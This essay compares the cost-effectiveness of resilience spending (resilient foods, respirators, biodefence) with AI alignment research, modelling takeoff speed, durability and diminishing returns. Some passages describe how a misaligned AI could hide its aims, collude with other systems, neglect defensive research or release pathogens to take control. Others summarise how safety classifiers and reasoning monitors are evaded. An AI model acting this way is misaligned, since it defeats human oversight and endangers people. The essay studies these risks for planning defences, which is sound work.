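Anthropic's higher threshold covers help for expert teams whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but held this view "with some uncertainty". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), criticises the company for narrowing the threshold to replacing scarce experts, which leaves out other ways AI could help. Anthropic's judgement about experts matters more for existential risk than the one about novices, because it bears on whether the chance that an epidemic causes permanent catastrophe stays near 1 in 10,000.

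### The price of particular defences

Safeguards could also change the share of attacks prevented. In another scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders. By this estimate, the measures together would cut the risk by about two thirds.

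The survey does not include the cost of these safeguards, but a break-even calculation gives the most they could cost and still match alignment research. Lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% a year for twenty years would prevent an average of 0.17 epidemics. If one in 10,000 epidemics caused an existential catastrophe, this would lower existential risk by 0.17 basis points. In the alignment model, a billion dollars lowers the risk by 19 basis points, so the safeguards would match it only if they cost no more than $9 million. If one in 100 epidemics caused an existential catastrophe, they could cost about $900 million.

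Figures for other defences usually give a cost without an effect on existential risk:

| Defence | Cost | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for health systems worldwide | $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year | 20% of pandemics; 1% of extinction risk, by assumption |
| Early detection and control of outbreaks | $217 million to $279 million a year | No separate estimate |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade for viruses | $250 million to $750 million a year | No separate estimate |
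| Staff supporting the treaty against biological weapons, as of 2017 | Under $1 million a year | No separate estimate |

Grilo quoted the figures for early detection and the wildlife trade from a 2022 study of how to prevent new diseases from reaching people. Twenty years of early detection would cost about $5 billion. The 2008 survey's 2% risk comes to about 43 basis points over twenty years, so even a system that prevented every extinction-level pandemic would reduce the risk by only about 9 basis points per billion dollars. But if AI has made such pandemics five times as likely, in line with the rise in the experts' estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, early detection would need to prevent 44% of them to be as cost-effective as alignment research. To meet Open Philanthropy's much lower bar, it would need to prevent only 0.6% of them, even at the 2008 level of risk.

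None of these models covers stockpiled respirators or germicidal ultraviolet lamps, which kill microbes in indoor air. To match alignment research, a twenty-year programme costing $1 billion would have to prevent 44% of extinction-level pandemics at the 2008 level of risk, or about 9% if the risk is five times as high. That may be more achievable than it sounds. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose 1% because an attacker could design a disease to defeat vaccines and drugs. A good respirator works even if doctors have not recognised the disease, and an attacker cannot easily modify a virus to get through its filter.

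An outline that Denkenberger (2025) submitted to an estimation contest compares stockpiling for extreme pandemics with planning for them. The plans include germicidal light, air filters, housing essential workers at their workplaces, and providing for basic needs if infrastructure fails. The outline counts only the money that donors would spend, because it assumes that governments already fund stockpiles and response plans. Counting only donor money can change the result more than the details of the equipment do. For example, if donors spend $10 million to improve how a government uses $1 billion, the benefit per donated dollar is 100 times the benefit per government dollar.

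### When the attacker is an AI system

All these estimates assume a human attacker. Respirators and early detection would work just as well if a misaligned AI system released the pathogen. Checks on DNA orders would also help as long as the system had to buy from companies that carry them out. Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests would help much less, because a system acting on its own aims would not be responding to a request.

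Righetti's calculation also does not apply to a misaligned AI system, because it relies on the rarity of people who want to cause an epidemic, fewer than one in a million each year even among trained biologists. The chance of an attack by such a system depends instead on whether developers have failed to align it and whether it can act, which belong in the alignment model. A capable system could also study the defences in advance, release several diseases or attack power grids at the same time, so a defence that stops most human attackers might stop far fewer of its attacks. The size of this difference depends partly on how quickly the system improves.

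Biological defences may still reduce AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 5.7% chance of an AI catastrophe involves an engineered pandemic, and that $1 billion of defences would stop a fifth of those pandemics. The defences would lower the risk of catastrophe by 11 basis points, more than half the reduction in the alignment model for the same spending. This assumes that an AI system whose pandemic fails has no other way to take control. If it could switch to another method, the benefit would shrink towards zero.

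## How takeoff speed changes the comparison

A defence that works against an AI system with strong rivals may be useless against one that is far ahead of everyone else. How far ahead a system can get depends partly on takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might give one system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to take control despite all opposition.

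Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if every AI system improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. But if growth itself speeds up, he said, a small lead widens, and a sudden leap could let whoever makes it first take over. For example, if two developers are six months apart and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If progress speeds up to one doubling a month, the same six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable.

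What AI is improving also matters. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes a feedback loop in AI software alone from broader ones that also involve chip technology and chip production. A software-only explosion would by default concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion involving the whole supply chain would start more gradually and spread power across many countries and industries.

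### Splitting the value by scenario

Let f be the probability that a fast takeoff gives one system a decisive strategic advantage. The value of each kind of spending is then an average over two scenarios:

resilience = f × R_fast + (1 − f) × R_other

alignment = f × A_fast + (1 − f) × A_other

R and A are in basis points per billion dollars, and the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose that alignment research removes 20 basis points per billion in both scenarios (close to the 19 in the Oxford model) and that resilience spending achieves nothing in a fast takeoff.

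Zero is a reasonable first guess for the value of resilient foods. People who survive a famine still lose control of their future if the winning system is misaligned, and an aligned system can probably organise the food supply better than any plan written today. The guess is slightly too low because a war could come before the takeoff.

| f | Resilience with a sixfold lead | Ratio to alignment | Resilience with a hundredfold lead | Ratio to alignment |
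|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 6 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 3 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.6 | 200 | 10 |

A 50% chance of such a takeoff halves the value of resilience spending, and a 90% chance cuts it tenfold. That reverses a sixfold lead but not a hundredfold one. In general the two options tie when f equals 1 − 1/lead, which is 83% for a sixfold lead and 99% for a hundredfold one. ALLFED's published ratios for the resilient-food programme, which run from 4 to 20, would disappear at values of f between 75% and 95%. (Rethink Priorities also considers how uncertainty about AI should affect other causes in its 2026 model.)

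### When alignment research changes in value too

The value of alignment research probably depends on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, developers can find and correct failures in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. A fast takeoff leaves less time for this, which makes a catastrophe more likely. If the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.7% to 17% and tractability stays the same, alignment research becomes about three times as valuable.

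But the lack of time could also make the research less effective. A project that needs five years to produce a result may contribute nothing if takeoff begins next year. If tractability falls from 3% to 0.1% while the risk triples, alignment research keeps a tenth of its value. This table shows the ratio of resilience to alignment in each case, again with R_fast at zero.

| Alignment research in a fast takeoff | Sixfold lead, f = 0.5 | Sixfold lead, f = 0.9 | Hundredfold lead, f = 0.5 | Hundredfold lead, f = 0.9 |
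|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a tenth of its usual value) | 5.5 | 3.2 | 91 | 53 |
| 20 (unchanged) | 3 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 (tripled) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 25 | 3.6 |

A sixfold lead disappears once f passes 63% with the tripled value, or 98% with the reduced value. If alignment research were also worthless in a fast takeoff, f would not affect the ranking, because it would reduce the value of both options by the same factor. Believing that a fast takeoff is nearly certain and nearly hopeless is therefore no reason to prefer alignment research.

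There is little evidence about which row is right. AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research themselves, so a lot of research could still get done in a short takeoff. This helps only if people can tell whether the systems are doing the research honestly. Research on checking AI systems might therefore keep its value in a fast takeoff, even if slower projects lose theirs.

### Could defences matter against a superintelligence?

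Resilience spending may also have some value in a fast takeoff, and even a small amount could change the ranking. If f = 0.9, alignment research is worth 20 basis points per billion in both scenarios, and resilience is worth six times that (120) without a fast takeoff, then resilience has the higher expected value when R_fast is at least 9. That is about 7% of its value without a fast takeoff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no ordinary defence would stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. On this view, R_fast is zero for every kind of defence. The usual argument is that such a system would choose a better attack than any its opponents had thought of, so preparing for particular attacks achieves little.

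Buterin disputed this in his reply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings. In the worse one, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In 2030 it quietly spreads a dozen pathogens through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down survivors with drones. Kokotajlo (2025) republished Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

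Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin also estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, quick detection of infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. One measles case typically infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so only a reduction near the top of his range would be enough. A designed pathogen might spread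 even more easily than measles.

Software could also become much safer if developers use AI to find the serious flaws in a program before releasing it. Buterin proposes that people protect themselves against manipulation by using AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking, though he does not expect humanity to win such a conflict cleanly.

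All this holds only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot disable their defences by hacking, and does not control public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. Buterin also concedes that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

That concession covers most of the equation's fast scenario, which assumes a decisive strategic advantage. Buterin's argument is therefore more a reason to lower f than to raise R_fast, because better defences increase the lead a system needs before it can take control. Holding f fixed leaves out this benefit. If $1 billion of defences lowered f by half a percentage point, and half the systems that would have gained control were misaligned, the spending would reduce existential risk by 25 basis points, slightly more than alignment research does in the example.

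But the defences Buterin describes are air filters, secure software and protection from manipulation. Resilient foods would do little to stop an AI from taking control, so their R_fast could stay near zero even if Buterin is right.

In his comments, Kokotajlo agrees that a rival with an aligned AI could block any particular attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he doubts such a rival would exist. By 2028 in the scenario, the leading AI companies have absorbed or defeated their competitors, and almost all new technology comes from misaligned systems, which can neglect the defences that would stop them. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning a system to delay a careful company by more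 than that.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on intelligence explosions, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so defenders could tolerate a six-month delay. He also thought people could catch an AI neglecting defensive research by asking human experts to list promising ideas and comparing their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo answered that such gaps rarely alarm anyone. He said outsiders can already list safety measures that AI companies have failed to take, but they disagree about whether this shows bad intentions or an ordinary difference in priorities.

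Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, so rivalry between developers would not be enough to prevent this. Davidson thought people could offer one of the systems a better deal for exposing the others, since human institutions can make promises that an AI planning to break the law cannot. Finnveden agreed that people should try, but doubted that they would credibly offer a large share of future resources.

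In his own comment on the page, Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built one that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. The absence of such an AI is evidence about whether people build defences in time, not about whether the defences would work. It is still relevant to R_fast, because defences such as air filters reduce risk only if someone installs them.

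Even a successful defence might save lives without removing existential risk. Kokotajlo accepts that preparation could prevent a clean massacre, but says that humans would also have to defeat the AI's military to stop it from winning a war. If the AI wins, the existential loss is the same however many people survive.

Defences have better prospects when people lose control gradually. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to reduce harm once an AI capability exists and has spread. In one of its examples, institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until nobody can properly oversee them. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human approval and audits, or remove harmful AI decision-makers from companies and public offices. The paper offers these measures as illustrations and does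 not estimate how well they would work.

These measures belong mainly in R_other, because they need institutions that still function and have time to act. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and point out that measures against smoking took decades after people understood the harm. They also suggest giving defenders the most advanced AI systems first, so that defenders can fix software flaws before attackers with weaker systems find them. In a fast takeoff by a misaligned AI, the attacker is the most advanced system, so the attacker has the advantage instead.

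### Capability as a second switch

Whether a defence works depends on how capable the AI system is when it acts, as well as on takeoff speed. A system that needs existing laboratories, weapons, data centres and power grids has to get them from people, who can refuse or cut off access. A country with backup communications could also keep organising a response after a cyberattack. A stronger system with its own factories and robots would not need anything from people, so the same defences might only delay it.

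Suppose a defence is worth 40 basis points per billion against a system that still depends on existing infrastructure and nothing against a stronger one. R_fast is 40 times the chance that the system acts while still dependent. At f = 0.9, this chance would have to exceed 22% to maintain the sixfold lead.

Two things could make it lower. At ten times the usual pace of progress, a stage that would have lasted a year would last about five weeks. A system could also hide its aims until it was stronger. The AI in the *AI 2027* ending does this, attacking only after people have trusted it for years and it has built its own factories. But a system with rivals might not be able to wait, since one of them could overtake or expose it.

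A slow takeoff can end at the same level of capability as a fast one. The defences in R_other may therefore work for some years and then fail, unless developers have used the time to align their systems. Alignment research also depends on how capable the AI is. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, commented under Buterin's reply that a slightly superhuman AI might struggle to stop people from finding ways to test its aims, while a far stronger one could probably stop them.

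### Current evidence on f

The strongest recent evidence of a fast takeoff comes from inside one company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the assessment took eleven weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees.

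This estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check them properly.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that overall progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the pace of progress through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work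 has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. A simple extrapolation, in which each improvement speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed their views sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by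 November.

A miss of that size can mean that events have moved quickly, that the model was poor, or that METR's estimate is too high. The group's forecasts had already moved in both directions. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the most likely year for AI that matches people at every task, though its authors' median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By the spring, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

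Other forecasters also reacted to METR's assessment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He reports that alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

Most of these forecasts estimate when AI will reach a capability, which is not the same as f. Mowshowitz distinguishes when AI can do something from when it affects the physical world, when human decisions no longer matter, and when a takeover is visible. A 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 does not mean a 65% chance that one system gains a decisive strategic advantage. f could also be higher than a forecast for 2028, since a fast takeoff might begin later.

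The dates also depend on policy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry slowdown. A donor who thinks a pause is likely should use a lower f. The update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs by including the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the last stage to at least six months.

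Estimates of takeoff speed itself are closer to the input the equation requires. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper had not stressed enough how crude these estimates are, despite its forty-page explanation and Monte Carlo model.

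A fast takeoff also has to produce a large enough lead. The August update puts Chinese developers about four months behind the American leaders on one index of capability, though its authors suspect the real gap is wider. At ten times the usual pace, four months would equal more than three years of ordinary progress. But a gap between countries does not show that one company, or one AI system, is ahead of all its rivals.

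Suppose half of all software explosions would give one system a decisive strategic advantage. If a software explosion requires ten years of progress in one year, f is about 10% on Forethought's figures, and a sixfold lead for resilience falls only to 5.4. If it requires three years of progress in one year, f is about 30% and the lead is 4.2. Even if f is 65%, the highest AI Futures figure, resilience keeps a lead of 2.1 as long as alignment research is equally valuable in fast and slow takeoffs. But if alignment research is three times as valuable in a fast takeoff, the ratio falls to 0.9, which puts alignment research slightly ahead.

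## How long a dollar's protection lasts

Disaster preparations protect people only while they remain usable. If a nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year, a food plan that lasts 20 years covers about a 10% chance of war, and one that lasts 75 years covers about 37.5%. The models therefore multiply their result by the number of useful years, so doubling the years doubles the value of each dollar. (Over long periods this overstates the benefit a little, because the chance of at least one war in 75 years is 31%.)

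### Plans, research and trained people

Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, estimated a separate lifetime for each kind of preparation. Each step in their programme builds on the earlier ones. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Step | Cost | Useful years | Chance of feeding everyone after this step |
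|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | $1 million to $30 million | 3 to 30 | 1% to 10% |
| Research | $10 million to $100 million | 6 to 60 | 3% to 30% |
| Development outside the laboratory | $10 million to $100 million | 6 to 60 | 7% to 70% |
| Training | $10 billion to $100 billion | 10 | 9% to 90% |

The lifetimes are estimates based on judgement. The three-year minimum for plans is close to a presidential term, after which the officials who know the plan may leave. For a plan to last thirty years, somebody would have to keep it up to date. Training is expensive because it could take 3% of the world's people away from other activities for five hours a year.

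The S model takes its average of 20 years, with a range of 5 to 50, from this work. In the E model, Sandberg used an average of about 75 years, with a range of 30 to 150, based on how quickly industry replaces its plants and equipment. A method for converting fish-feed factories to make human food might stay technically sound for that long, but somebody in government also has to remember that it exists. Spread over 75 years, the E model's $40 million is only about $530,000 a year.

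Backups for industry have similar weak points. In their paper on lost electricity, Denkenberger and colleagues expect shortwave radios to work for decades, especially if they stay disconnected from the grid. Instructions for making hand tools should also remain valid because the tools don't change. Government plans are more fragile because staff leave, so the team suggests spending some of the budget on training their successors.

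### Respirators and expiry dates

The lifetime of protective equipment is easier to check. Many disposable N95 respirators have a shelf life of five years (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz, 2025, *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*). A reusable respirator's facepiece may last ten years and its filters five.

The expiry dates on respirators look cautious. When the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested a sample of stockpiled respirators that were 5 to 12 years old, 98% still met its performance requirements. But a respirator loses its official approval when it expires, so an employer who must provide approved ones has to replace it. Regulators can make exceptions for hospitals during an emergency.

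An N95 costs about $1 and a reusable respirator $20 to $40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. N95s are cheaper only if each worker needs very few. The United States has about 50 million essential workers, and in 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, just over ten days' supply at one a day. A 90-day supply of N95s would cost $4.5 billion, or $900 million a year if the government replaced it every five years. One reusable respirator can last a worker for a whole pandemic. The Federation estimates that reusable respirators would cost about $3 per worker per year, or $150 million a year for all of them.

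A stockpile lasts only as long as someone pays to renew it. Lethbridge News Now reported that millions of N95s in Canada's national stockpile had expired years before COVID-19 and had not been replaced. Auditors told a Canadian House of Commons committee that audits and reviews had been finding problems with the stockpile's management for more than a decade.

Many governments then bought more than they could use. *States trash masks and pandemic gear as huge stockpiles linger and expire* (Peltz and Lieb, 2023) found that at least 15 American states had thrown away protective equipment, including more than 18 million masks. Wisconsin legislators cut $17.2 million that would have paid to store a 60-day supply for two years. Ontario has written off $1.4 billion of equipment since 2021, according to *Ontario wrote off $1.4 billion of personal protective equipment, auditor finds* (105.9 The Region,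 2025). The province was still buying at pandemic levels after demand had fallen. Global News reports that another 86 million of Ontario's N95s could expire unused before the end of the decade.

N95s last about five years, so a model that credits one purchase with twenty years of protection makes them look four times as cost-effective as they are, unless it also counts the cost of three replacements.

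### When AI ends the usefulness early

In the resilient-food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI would make food preparation stop being useful sooner, because it might either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a failed harvest. They give this as one reason for counting AI risk over 100 years and food preparation over a shorter period. But neither range for food preparation includes a forecast of AI, since one comes from the 2016 estimates and the other from the replacement of industrial equipment.

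The correction is simple if AI makes the preparation irrelevant at a constant yearly rate, h. The chance that the preparation still matters after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over the T years it would otherwise last gives the expected number of useful years:

(1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h

At h = 20% a year, preparation that would last 20 years has an expected useful life of 4.9 years, and preparation that would last 75 years has one of 5.0 years. The S estimate therefore falls fourfold and the E estimate fifteenfold. Expected useful life can't exceed 1/h, five years here, however durable the preparation is. The table applies the formula to the two food models' total values, in basis points per billion dollars.

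| h | S model: useful years | S model: value | E model: useful years | E model: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,700 | 75 | 1,300 |
| 2% | 16 | 3,000 | 39 | 670 |
| 5% | 13 | 2,300 | 20 | 340 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 1,600 | 10 | 170 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 910 | 5.0 | 87 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 370 | 2.0 | 35 |

Every value in the table is above alignment's 19, but food's lead is much smaller in the published average ratios, which are 20 in the S model and 10 in the E model. If alignment research keeps its full value, these ratios fall to 4.9 and 0.7 at h = 20%. To match alignment research on the published ratios, food preparation has to stay useful for one year in the S model and seven and a half years in the E model.

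The two models' results for nuclear war also diverge when both assume that protection lasts about five years, because Sandberg's assumption of long-lasting protection no longer offsets his low estimate of the damage. Preparing for nuclear war is then worth about 370 basis points per billion dollars in the S model and 86 in the E model.

The E model's total should be somewhat higher, because Sandberg's estimate of the yearly chance of war starts at 0.7% and averages 0.5% over the whole period. If only the first few years matter, using 0.7% instead of 0.5% raises the total from 87 to about 120.

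Delays reduce a dollar's expected protection. If h = 20% and a programme takes three years to complete, there is a 45% chance that AI makes it irrelevant before it protects anyone.

A high h favours cheap preparations over durable ones. At the midpoints (geometric means) of Denkenberger and Pearce's ranges, development adds 13 percentage points to the chance of feeding everyone, costs $32 million and lasts 19 years. Plans add 3 points, cost $5.5 million and last 9.5 years. Without AI, development provides about 50% more protection per dollar than plans. At h = 20%, the useful life of development falls to 4.9 years and that of plans to 4.3, and plans provide about 13% more protection per dollar.

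The loss applies only to money spent in advance. A government that pays the staff of an outbreak-detection system each year can stop paying when AI makes the system unnecessary, so the benefit per dollar hardly changes.

Some preparations might also remain useful after dangerous AI arrives. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AI system. Shortwave radios and hand tools would then be essential. If that possibility lowered h for backup industry from 20% to 10%, preparation that would otherwise last 25 years would have 9.2 useful years instead of 5.0.

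The value of h is very uncertain. It should be lower than the yearly chance that AI reaches expert level, because having AI that can do research would not immediately make it possible to feed people when sunlight is blocked. Someone unsure about h should average the useful years that each possible rate implies, rather than the rates themselves. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, a 75-year asset has an expected 29 useful years. Using the average rate of 10.5% would give only 9.5 years.

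### How alignment research goes out of date

Alignment research can lose its value too, because a method that works on today's AI systems may fail on later ones. Suppose the systems whose aims will determine humanity's long-term future arrive at a yearly rate a, and a research result becomes obsolete at a yearly rate g. The chance that the result still works when those systems arrive is a ÷ (a + g).

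If alignment results become obsolete at a rate of 20% a year and the decisive AI systems arrive at the same rate, a result has a 50% chance of still being useful when those systems arrive. If the systems arrive at a rate of only 2% a year, the chance falls to 9%. Early AI therefore shortens the useful life of food preparation but gives alignment results less time to become obsolete.

With both rates at 20%, the estimate for alignment research falls from 19 to 9.5 basis points per billion dollars. Based on the published ratios, food is then slightly ahead again in the E model, at 1.3 times the value of alignment research. This may undervalue alignment research, since the estimate that doubling the work would avert 3% of bad outcomes may already account for results going out of date.

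Safety methods have aged at very different rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate AI models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Because the filter is separate from the chatbot, Anthropic could use the method with newer chatbots, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But some attacks got past the first version, such as splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a redesign to stop them.

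Other defences lasted less well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attempts to manipulate language models. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions could also lose its value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that new training methods or designs could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading. Research on this kind of monitoring is worth much less if the AI systems that matter most do not reason in words.

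Denkenberger and colleagues chose a long period for AI risk partly because they were estimating the cost of whole research careers. If decisive systems have a 20% chance of arriving each year, a researcher would probably complete only about five years of a thirty-year career before they arrive. The lost years matter less if donors pay salaries year by year, because they can stop paying when the work no longer helps.

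### Permanent and temporary gains

Temporary protection can have a permanent benefit. A food plan may be usable for only five years, but if it prevents a permanent collapse in that time, humanity keeps its future. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that alignment gains are permanent while resilience gains are temporary. The conversion factor already includes the permanent benefit, so giving either the food or the alignment estimate extra credit for permanence would count it twice.

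In an example from Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for just five years raises humanity's expected future from 5,117 to 5,145 years, a gain of 28.6 years. Most of this gain depends on the risk falling after the first century. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the same action would add only about 2.5 years.

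Muñoz Morán also doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological change weakens their effects and somebody else might eventually have done the same thing. The second reason applies to alignment research even when a result never goes out of date. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery three years later, the donor has bought a three-year head start. If decisive systems arrive at a rate of 20% a year, there is a 45% chance that they arrive during those three years.

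Alignment research would have an advantage if the problem had to be solved only once. An aligned AI system might help align its successors and prevent wars and famines, a benefit that the alignment model leaves out. But developers may have to solve the problem again for each generation of AI. If each of ten generations carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, research that makes only the first one safe removes about a tenth of the total risk.

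## How fast returns fall as funding grows

The ALLFED models assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a field's total spending buys the same gain. In the S model, raising spending on resilient foods from $1 million to $100 million takes about 6.6 doublings and prevents 30% of the loss from a nuclear war, so each doubling prevents about 4.5%. The doubling from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as the one from $50 million to $100 million, at a fiftieth of the cost. In symbols:

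total benefit = k × ln(total spent)

value of the next dollar = k ÷ total spent

The constant k measures how much a field gains from a proportional increase in its money.

Cotton-Barratt explains why a research field might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, and that hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones. The three groups then cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to solve, and each brings the same benefit.

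Returns follow a logarithmic curve fairly well even when researchers cannot tell which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, they work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the one before. On a logarithmic curve, the next unit of work after 1,000 units is worth a fifth as much as after 200. In the simulation, it is worth about a quarter as much. The approximation is worse near the beginning and end of a field's development, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

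Drug research shows how steeply returns can fall. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. If returns were logarithmic, cumulative spending would have had to rise a hundredfold to produce that fall. Approvals per dollar have recovered slightly since 2010, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug approvals among the evidence that returns are logarithmic, but neither resilient food nor alignment research has a comparable record to test this on.

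### Where the 1.44 comes from

The alignment model is based on a guess that doubling the work of 500 researchers would avert another 3% of bad outcomes. Under logarithmic returns, that doubling is worth k × ln 2, where k is a constant, so the average new researcher contributes k × ln 2 ÷ 500. The first new researcher contributes k ÷ 500, which is 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44, times the average.

The first new researcher therefore averts 0.0087% of bad outcomes and the last averts 0.0043%, assuming new researchers are as good as existing ones.

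The adjustment is small because the 3% covers only one doubling. A different curve would not change it much. The adjustment would be 1.21 if the value of the next researcher were inversely proportional to the square root of the field's size, and 2 if it were inversely proportional to the square. The food estimate covers more than six doublings, so the choice of curve matters much more there.

### How far the curve carries the food result

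In the S model, the next dollar spent on resilient food in 2022 is 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar spent on alignment research, and the 100 millionth dollar is 6 times as cost-effective. The chance of war and the danger from AI are the same in both comparisons. The ratio falls only because total funding for resilient food rises from under $1 million to $100 million, while alignment funding stays at $3 billion.

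(In one passage, Denkenberger and colleagues put the next dollar at about 5 times the programme's average in the S model and 3 times in the E model. Their own ratios imply 20 and 10, and so does a logarithmic curve.)

At the 100 millionth dollar, total spending on alignment is thirty times total spending on food, but an extra dollar for food is only six times as cost-effective as one for alignment. Doubling the money spent on food therefore buys a fifth as much as doubling the money spent on alignment. Food is still ahead per dollar because doubling its funding costs a thirtieth as much.

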